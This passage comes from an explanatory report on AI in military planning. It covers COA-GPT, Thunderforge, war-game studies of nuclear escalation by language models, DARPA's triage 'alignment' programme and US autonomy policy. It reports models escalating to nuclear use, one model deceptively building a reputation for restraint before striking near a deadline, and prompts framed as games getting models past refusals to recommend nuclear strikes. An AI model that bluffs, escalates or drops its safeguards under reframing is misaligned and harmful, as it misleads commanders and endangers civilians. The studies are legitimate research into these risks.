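A proposed plan is harder to check than a proposed target. An analyst can compare a target with photographs or phone records, but a plan's success depends on what the enemy does next. Earlier plan generators such as CADET worked from rules that experts had written. A language model can draft a plan from ordinary text, so a staff can use it for an unfamiliar mission without waiting for programmers to write new rules.

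Developers first give the model standing instructions that set out its role, some military doctrine and the format of its answers. An officer adds the mission, the terrain and the forces on each side. The model returns one or more courses of action, the officer comments on them, and the model revises them. A simulator can then play out the plan and score it. None of this retrains the model, so the doctrine and comments affect its answers only while they are part of the text it is processing.

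### COA-GPT: a plan in seconds

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), of the US Army Research Laboratory, tested this method in *COA-GPT* with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one of which could also read a map. They supplied only a few sentences of doctrine, which named the main forms of attack and defence.

The test took place in a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*. The 16 friendly units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model received the exact position of every unit on both sides. It gave each friendly unit one order, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The units followed those orders until the battle ended.

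Before the battle, the model revised its plan in response to two comments. One told it to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The other told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split most of the remaining force between the two enemy artillery units. Goecks and Waytowich used the same comments for every plan to keep the comparison fair. The revised plans scored higher, which shows that the model could carry out corrections, but people supplied the tactical ideas.

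Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version with comments scored 3.4 per cent lower on average than a human expert.

That is a good result for a model that wrote its plan in seconds, but the comparison with the expert was uneven because the expert controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while the model could not change its orders once the fighting began. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is why the model's plans lost more friendly units than any other method. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones.

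The scoring partly hid this difference. A side gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each unit lost. Suppose one plan gets all 16 units across, destroys 14 enemy units and loses ten of its own. Another gets 14 across, destroys eight and loses two. Both score 200, although few commanders would consider them equally good. The published scoring rules also give no points for seizing the objective.

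The enemy was easy to plan against because its ground units defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The experiment shows that a language model can turn a mission into orders a simulator can execute. It provides little evidence of how well the model would plan against an opponent who adapts, which was the problem RAID's developers had tried to solve with live players.

### Thunderforge

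In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, chose Scale AI to lead a much larger project called Thunderforge. Breaking Defense reports that the project is meant to speed up large-scale military planning. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the prototype combines Scale AI's software agents, Microsoft's language model technology and a platform from Anduril, a defence company whose software merges data from drones and other sensors. These agents are programs that use a language model to work through tasks with many steps.

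Thunderforge's first users were to be the US headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe. COA-GPT gave orders to 16 units, whereas Defense One reports that Thunderforge would help develop campaigns and allocate resources across a region, and would include war games between software agents.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an item in Breaking Defense, reports that both headquarters were using the technology by October 2026. It says that agents can build simulation scenarios in hours that used to take specialists weeks. It also reports a test in which planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality.

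The same number appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's eBook. Neither the digest nor the advertisement names the organisation that ran the test or explains how it measured quality. The advertisement also makes the broader claim of a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis covers only the work staffs do before drafting options. If it takes ten hours of a 30-hour planning process, cutting it by 36 per cent saves 3.6 hours, or 12 per cent of the total.

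Language models could plausibly save time at this stage, because much of mission analysis consists of reading and summarising long documents, which they do well. But a faster summary is not evidence of a better plan. A strong trial of Thunderforge would go beyond CADET's blind grading by giving several staffs the same mission, assigning the software to half of them at random, and testing the finished plans against a live opponent.

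The armed forces are pressing ahead without waiting for such evidence. During the war with Iran, when Central Command was already using Claude through Maven, technical experts sat with Transportation Command staff and prototyped dozens of apps, Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Another tool is meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds", according to Tucker (2026) in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

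### The first escalation games

A plan can achieve its immediate aim and still start a larger war. Researchers have tested for this danger mostly by having models play national leaders in a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run several invented countries. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an early version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI, a university institute, points out in its summary of the paper that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind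 those people prefer.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and changed markedly with the details of the scenario. Because it included human players, the study gave better evidence of how models differ from people than a game played only by models. But developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

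### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a scholar at King's College London, used three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time.

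The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each action but not its score, which ran from −95 to 1,000. In general, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

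Payne also built in accidents. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. The program showed the opponent the harsher action without indicating that it was a mistake.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached "tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
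| Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

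GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in all of them and won three-quarters, whereas in games without a deadline it reached that level 17 per cent of the time and never won. In one game, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes on the next turn, just before the deadline. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold.

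Claude used its reputation differently. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, where the conflict turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents had a record of this behaviour but didn't adjust to it.

### What the numbers count

The figure of 95 per cent for games involving tactical nuclear use may be too high. It counts every action with a score of at least 450, the score for a limited nuclear strike, but two of those actions, scored 850 and 950, are threats. A player who went straight from conventional fighting to a threat against cities would count as having used nuclear weapons, even if no weapon had exploded. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, though some of those games may have later included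 a real strike.

The accident rule matters even more for full strategic nuclear war, since accidents caused two of the three cases. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of smaller nuclear strikes in another, and accidents raised both to full-scale war. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, therefore questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. Payne's paper clearly states which two cases were accidents, but it is easy to misread the table's 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 as meaning that the model chose full-scale war.

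Those two cases still have some value as evidence, because accidents and unauthorised acts can happen in a real crisis, and a leader who chooses a final nuclear warning leaves little margin for them. The game is better evidence that GPT-5.2 would take that risk than that it would choose to destroy cities.

### Rules, goals or the models themselves?

The scoring gave the models a reason to escalate. If one side launched a conventional assault, worth 80 points, and the other tested a nuclear weapon as a warning, worth 250, the second side gained territory. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Civilian deaths and the lasting effects of a nuclear war did not count in deciding who won.

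The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the alliance scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect. In the regime survival scenario, defeat meant the end of the country's independence. In the first-strike scenario, the model was told that its enemy was about to attack and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that then chose nuclear action was partly following its briefing.

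*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two nuclear-armed countries argued over a border. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when one side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

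League and Dawson suggest that goals, rather than the models themselves, may drive escalation. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the goals from that of free-form moves. Payne's results also count against an explanation based on goals alone, because the game's rules rewarded escalation but the models differed in how readily they escalated. Under the same alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities and ended after 16 turns.

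Training data is another possible cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that published work on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They express more doubt in private, but a model learns mainly from public statements. This explanation is plausible, but outside researchers cannot easily test it because developers do not publish their training data.

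Panda and Reddie also describe Payne as linking training on human feedback to escalation, but his hypothesis is closer to the opposite. He suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained by default, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome its restraint. The deadlines do not prove this, because they appeared only in certain scenarios, and GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the threat of regime change or a first strike in those scenarios as well as to the shortage of time.

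### Would people have played differently?

Nobody has shown how human players would behave under Payne's rules. League and Dawson point out that war games give people a strong bias towards action that does not match real life. Players know that nobody will die, and a game in which both sides wait can seem pointless. A fair comparison would put people in the same scenarios, with the same scoring and deadlines. If people also used nuclear weapons in most games, the high rate would be better evidence about the game than about AI.

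*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, also compares models' actions with human behaviour in real territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so human leaders look far more restrained than the models in Payne's games. But Payne warns that the historical record is short and contains no crisis between great powers that ended in nuclear war. People might be less restrained in a worse crisis.

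Panda and Reddie go further and argue that games between models are not really war games, because the purpose of a war game is to study how people think under pressure. On their view, Payne's results are data only about language models. This is a sound objection to using the games to predict how human leaders would behave. It matters less when a staff is deciding whether to trust a model's advice, because the staff then needs to know the model's own tendencies.

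### Advising a leader instead of playing one

A model that plays a leader in a war game can act on its own choices. A model that advises can affect events only if the person it advises accepts its recommendation, or if its account of the options influences what that person considers. Most nuclear-armed states say people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence that decision as an adviser than to make it.

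In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. A model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice, randomised the order of the options and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

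Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats appeared in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The low rate of nuclear use might suggest that models are safer as advisers than as leaders.

Giving a language model an advisory role does not by itself stop it from recommending nuclear use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country facing an enemy without nuclear weapons. The prompt presented the situation as an academic game and told the models that their leaders expected them to win. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs under every condition, even when their side was already winning comfortably.

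GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Study | Role | What the set-up rewarded | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader, over many turns | Territory, which went to the side that escalated further | Reached "tactical use" or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser, one decision | Winning, which a launch guaranteed | Recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs |
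| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser, one decision | No score or stated goal of winning | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The percentages are not directly comparable because a game offers many chances to cross the nuclear threshold. Even a 2 per cent chance per turn would add up to about 33 per cent over 20 turns. Repeated chances cannot explain Touchent's results, which came from single decisions. An adviser told to win whatever the consequences can be more dangerous than a leader who is free to compromise, and those instructions may come from a programmer rather than the commander.

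The language and framing of a prompt can also change what a model recommends. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a further test, every prompt told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. It mentioned moral consequences and human lives more often when reasoning in Japanese, although neither was in the prompt. Touchent also found that several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but would answer when the same choice was a move in a game. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence of what a model would recommend inside planning software that describes the decision differently.

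### Asking the same question twice

An officer who asks a model for advice usually sees one answer. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model was asked each escalation question five times and gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of them. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who saw only one run might therefore receive a confident case for a nuclear threat without knowing that the model could also have recommended a non-nuclear option.

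Asking a model the same question repeatedly would reveal this instability, but consistent answers would not necessarily be good advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts for comparison, so the benchmark cannot show which answers were right. Its fixed options also left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers reran a sample and let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

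Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap could reflect real differences in policy or a stereotype in the training data. If it is a stereotype, an American staff that used such a model to play North Korea might prepare for an opponent much readier to make nuclear threats than the real one, and its precautions could then look threatening to North Korea.

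Scale AI, which leads Thunderforge, helped to create NDM Bench. *Introducing NDM Bench* (Scale AI, 2026) states that AI should support human judgement and should not make nuclear decisions. The company has a commercial interest in that distinction because it sells AI tools that support decisions. Its own benchmark gives a reason to test AI advice as strictly as automated decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could worsen leaders' blind spots and flood them with information during a crisis, even if people keep the final say.

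Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no war game that uses language models should be used in real planning until there is a safety case, meaning a documented argument that outsiders can check. One concern is that models can both play the sides and decide what happens. For example, a model playing a general might order a "limited" strike, and another model acting as referee might rule that the enemy accepts it as limited. The staff may then conclude that the strike is safe, even though both judgements could come from the same patterns in text rather than from evidence about the enemy.

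Panda and Reddie see more value in models that assist human players. A model could write the scenario, suggest enemy responses that the players had missed, or search hundreds of pages of notes after the game. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The organisers were testing whether an off-the-shelf system could play a credible opponent, not evaluating NATO's decisions. Because one side was human, they could ask the players afterwards which Russian moves had seemed wrong and why.

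## In the Moment: DARPA's attempt to delegate triage decisions

Experts often disagree about hard decisions, so Jensen and colleagues might not have been able to say which nuclear recommendations were right even if they had had experts' answers for comparison. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people would hand such decisions to software. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, it observed that two seasoned leaders facing the same battlefield situation may decide differently. The programme has worked mainly on battlefield triage, in which a medic without enough time or supplies chooses whom to treat first.

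The aim goes beyond decision support. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, quote DARPA as seeking algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities in difficult domains". DARPA calls a domain difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and people must decide under pressure with limited resources and conflicting values.

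Engineers often judge an autonomous system by its error rate, but they cannot measure one for decisions that have no right answer. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) therefore defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision, and proposes to build it by giving software the attributes of trusted people, such as their tolerance of risk or attachment to rules. The programme calls this match "alignment", so software can be aligned with one medic but not another.

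### From a medic's answers to a matching algorithm

The researchers start by writing triage scenarios in which defensible choices conflict. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attribute for saving as many lives as possible. A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured soldiers before one who is critically injured, if that means more soldiers will survive.

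Medics then work through a series of these scenarios. Cohn and colleagues turn each medic's answers into a curve showing how often the medic leans each way, because a single average would hide the variation. They estimated that an accurate curve requires 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario. Asking that many was impractical, so one trial used about 12 questions per attribute and estimated the rest of the curve statistically.

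Next, engineers tune software to a chosen profile. One version is a language model given written instructions about what to prioritise. Another searches a store of past triage decisions and adapts one that fits both the patient and the profile.

Finally, participants review the choices of several anonymous decision-makers, some closer to their own profile than others. They rate how much they trust each one and say whether they would let it decide in future. The researchers do not tell them which decision-makers are software.

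### The robber and the shop clerk

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes a rural ambulance crew who can take only one patient. While loading a wounded man after a shooting, they learn that a shop clerk inside is in equally serious condition, and that the man in the ambulance is the robber who shot the clerk.

Suppose the software considers two attributes: continuing to care for a current patient, and favouring patients with more moral merit. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method in which a language model rates each option on each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target profile. The ratings below are invented, and the distance is the sum of the differences on the two attributes.

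| Option | Continuing care | Moral merit | Distance from medic A (0.8, 0.3) | Distance from medic B (0.3, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the robber | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Unload him and take the clerk | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Software tuned to medic A picks the robber, while software tuned to medic B picks the clerk. A medic who scores 0.9 on both attributes is 0.8 away from either option, so the formula produces a tie. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which tests this method on other kinds of question, excludes ties when it calculates accuracy. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a medic who feels torn between two patients may be the one who most wants help.

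Hu and colleagues gave this scenario to the language model Llama 2 with instructions to value continuing care. Its answer was to take the robber and call another ambulance for the clerk, although the scenario did not mention one.

### Can a language model follow a profile?

Hu and colleagues tested four models on 62 scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral merit and saving the most people. For each attribute, they wrote one set of instructions for a high score and another for a low one. To get a low fairness score, they told the model to favour patients of high social status and added that "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". The technique can therefore make a model more prejudiced as easily as it can make it fairer.

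An untuned model has no target, so its scores against the high and low targets averaged 50 per cent. With instructions, the larger Llama 2 model reached 78 per cent. It reached 85 per cent when the researchers ran it five times with the high instructions and five times with the low ones, then subtracted the low votes from the high votes. For example, a patient chosen in four of the five high-fairness runs and one of the five low-fairness runs would score three. One model, Falcon, remained just below 50 per cent even with this method.

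*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, which scored 66 to 75 per cent with instructions alone. A separate model built to assess which values are relevant to a choice reached 83 per cent. All these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better.

Even a higher score would show that a model understands an instruction such as "favour the innocent patient", but not that it can predict what a particular surgeon would do. The scenario writers labelled the options themselves and intended the right label to be obvious, and another researcher checked the labels. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) came closer to testing prediction by asking three leading models of the time to match one clinician's triage preferences. Success varied considerably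 between models and methods.

Even the labels are debatable. In another scenario from Hu and colleagues, a medic has six casualties and an inexperienced helper. The medic can treat three patients and leave three to the helper, which gives the first group a high chance of survival and the second a low one. Or the two can treat all six together, which gives each patient a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label splitting the patients as the risk-averse choice.

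If the chances are 90, 30 and 60 per cent, either choice would save 3.6 people on average. The number of survivors varies less if the patients are split, which supports the label. But a cautious medic might refuse to leave anyone with a 30 per cent chance. Llama 2 chose the labelled answer, but its justification was that treating everyone together would probably save fewer people, which was not stated in the scenario.

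### Do people trust software that shares their priorities?

In an early trial, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. The trial covered two attributes, saving the most lives and preserving patients' quality of life.

The researchers then cut the number of questions and displayed injury severity scores to make the trade-offs clearer. In the next study, alignment on saving lives predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but the results for quality of life remained weak. After seeing this, they developed a new way of scoring the attributes and reanalysed the same study, and alignment then predicted trust and willingness to delegate for both. That is encouraging, but researchers who change the scoring after a disappointing result may find a pattern that exists only in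 those data, so the new method needed a test on new participants.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports better results from DARPA's evaluation team. When 64 military medical staff had to choose between aligned software and an untuned version, they chose the aligned software 85 per cent of the time. Kitware gives the same figure as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60 per cent.

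However, the correlation between alignment and trust ratings was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible because a forced choice records even a slight preference. The forced choice also does not show whether participants would rather have made the decision themselves or left it to a colleague.

Smith and colleagues found a similar link among 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker made the same kind of choice as the participant. They also suggest that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the software, but their test of that combination found no statistically significant effect.

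Concealing the software's identity lets researchers study shared priorities separately from attitudes to AI. But a medic using such a system in the field would know it was AI. In a triage experiment at Arizona State University, Lee found that participants never delegated to a partner with different goals, and delegated more often to human partners who shared their goals than to automated ones. The blind trials may therefore overstate how readily medics would delegate to AI in the field.

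Britain ran its own trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, reports that participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had assessed was AI. It gives no results, and Langford's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that the analysis was still under way.

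### Agreement is not correctness

The main objection to the method is that people can share a bad judgement. A medic who favours members of their own unit may trust software that does the same, and both could neglect a stranger with a better claim to treatment. Agreeing with the software might also give the medic less reason to check it, which could increase automation bias.

Software with the same priorities as a medic, such as saving the most lives, may still misread a patient's blood pressure and choose the wrong person to treat. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate should weigh a system's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. The triage experiments mostly supplied the medical facts, which a person or a machine would have to establish first on a battlefield.

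Some of these choices also have a legally correct answer. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which of the wounded are treated first. In one scenario from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The untuned model chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse, while the model tuned to moral merit chose the other person. If the more seriously injured patient were a captured enemy soldier, the same tuning could violate the convention. McVay and colleagues measured both moral merit and loyalty to one's own unit, so armed forces would have to decide which parts of a medic's profile the software may copy.

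DARPA's reply starts from the lack of an agreed answer, since a higher accuracy score cannot decide between experts who disagree after considering the same facts. Turek includes subject expertise among the attributes software might need, and McVay and colleagues describe the goal as AI "beyond competence", so alignment is meant to add to medical skill. This is a good reply when two competent medics would make different but lawful choices, but it does not show that the preferences medics share are good.

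Dstl suggests that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners. The trust results are a problem for that idea, because a novice whose priorities differ from the expert's may trust the software less, even when the expert is right.

### Will the same profile work elsewhere?

McVay and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether a medic's answers at a desk predict what the medic does under fire. They report that the desk-based profiles predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and responses to threats. This is useful evidence that such answers are predictive, though their slides do not give the size of these effects, and the simulation posed no risk of injury.

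The programme's researchers differ on how widely a profile should apply. Cohn and colleagues describe the attributes as stable traits that apply across domains. *From Talk to Triage* argues for adjusting alignment to each domain, task and user. On that view, a triage profile would need new measurements before anyone used it for another task.

The second phase will test this. HSToday reports that DARPA originally planned to move from triage in small units to mass casualty events. According to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 extends the work to cyber defence, where software must balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Loyalty to one's own unit has no obvious equivalent among those choices. Kitware says this phase aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation".

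### From treating the wounded to using force

Critics may also worry that delegating triage decisions will make it easier to delegate decisions about force. DARPA's 2022 announcement listed combat alongside triage and disaster relief as settings with no single right answer. Cohn and colleagues write that their methods could apply to rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force.

Copying someone's priorities would then have different consequences. One of McVay and colleagues' attributes measures how much medics prioritize their own safety. In triage, this affects whether a medic runs to a casualty under fire. In software that advises on an attack, a similar setting could determine how much danger soldiers accept to spare civilians. The enemy and the civilians would bear the consequences of a profile they had not chosen.

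DARPA has taken the ethics seriously. Its podcast *When Should Machines Decide* features the programme's advisers on ethical, legal and social questions, and describes the goal as AI that people are "willing to trust" without being foolish to do so. Dstl calls In the Moment a fundamental research programme, not a system ready for the field. This shows that DARPA recognises the danger, but it does not limit where others may apply the results.

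Smith and colleagues argue that some decisions must be made within seconds, when waiting for a person to decide would lead to deaths. The argument is most convincing when no medic can reach the casualties or one medic faces dozens of them. Other triage projects delegate less. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and Pradhan, 2026) combines drones and wearable sensors to assess wounded soldiers but keeps the final decision under human oversight. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), from a team in a separate DARPA competition, proposes a tool that supports expert responders without replacing their judgement. Over time, full delegation could also leave medics out of practice at making hard moral choices, which critics call moral deskilling.

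### ASIMOV: measuring how hard a decision is

A commander who delegates a decision needs to know whether the software can handle that particular situation. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (January 2024) invited proposals for a programme on this problem. The programme seeks numerical measures of how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous system and how ready the system is to operate in it.

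Suppose a drone is looking for enemy tanks. The decision may be fairly easy in an empty desert with clear visibility. It becomes harder if the tank is beside a market, the latest photograph is a day old and the radio link may fail. A useful benchmark would stop a commander from treating success in the desert as evidence that the drone can operate near the market.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* reports an $8 million contract for CoVar and describes plans for an "ethical autonomy language" that testers could use to assess such scenarios. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the proposed framework to the technology readiness scale, which Cougaar Software used to describe its product's progress.

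The comparison only partly fits. Engineers can check whether a radio works in the rain, but people may disagree about whether danger to ten civilians makes a decision harder than uncertainty about one target does. Even a high readiness score would only be evidence of how the system performed in tests, and someone would still have to decide whether to permit its use.

DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven ASIMOV contracts, under a headline about assessing ethics for autonomous weapons. Keller reports that the programme lasts 24 months, so the contracts would finish around the end of 2026 if they kept to schedule. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, describes the benchmarks as a goal of the programme. The seven contractors are each taking a different approach, so DARPA may have to choose between scales that rank the same situation differently.

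## Who sets the limits: official rules and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Law, policy and contracts set the limits on a system's use, though test scores can inform decisions about whether to use it. Governments wrote most of the rules with weapons in mind. The rules often don't cover a target that software recommends and a person approves, or cover it only in general terms.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover a target that software recommends and a person approves? |
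|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Every party to an armed conflict | Yes, because it governs the attack itself |
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | The US defence department | Yes, in general terms |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The US defence department | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nobody legally; more than 50 states have endorsed it | Yes, mainly through training |
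| US nuclear policy law, 2024 | The US government, as a statement of policy | No; it concerns how people carry out a president's nuclear decision |
| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | Nobody legally; both leaders made the commitment | No; it concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Hegseth memorandum, January 2026 | The US defence department, and suppliers through their contracts | Yes, but it promotes such tools |
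| Red Cross recommendations | Nobody | Yes, directly |
| UN draft text, December 2025 | Nobody yet | Probably not |

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued its main rule on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase or require a human in the loop. It allows autonomous weapons, though most need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

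The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones by who selects the target. If an officer sees 12 enemy tanks on a screen and orders an attack on that formation, the officer has selected a "specific target group", so missiles that divide the tanks among themselves are semi-autonomous. If the officer instead launches missiles to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres, the missiles are autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group.

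If software finds the 12 tanks and lists their positions, and the officer approves all 12 in eight seconds, the directive's definitions still count this as a person selecting the targets. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes systems that point out possible targets to operators and rank the targets those operators have selected. It doesn't set a minimum time for the decision or specify what evidence the operator must see.

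The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it may not apply to the software. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people needed to make them self-sufficient. The Maven Smart System sends fire orders to artillery units, which supports treating it as related equipment. But staff also use it for briefings and documents, which makes it look more like a general information system.

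The classification affects how much checking the software gets. A semi-autonomous weapon system does not need the senior review, but it still needs realistic testing, trained operators and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Systems that go through the senior review must also have monitoring that identifies changes in "data inputs" which could cause failures. An out-of-date database entry like the one for the school in Minab is that kind of problem, but the monitoring rule would not cover software that only recommends targets.

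### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It does not mention appropriate levels of human judgement. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A system with a person on the loop could meet that standard even if that person approved no targets beforehand.

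A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid rewrite. Gallego asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that officials were then hurrying to meet the deadline.

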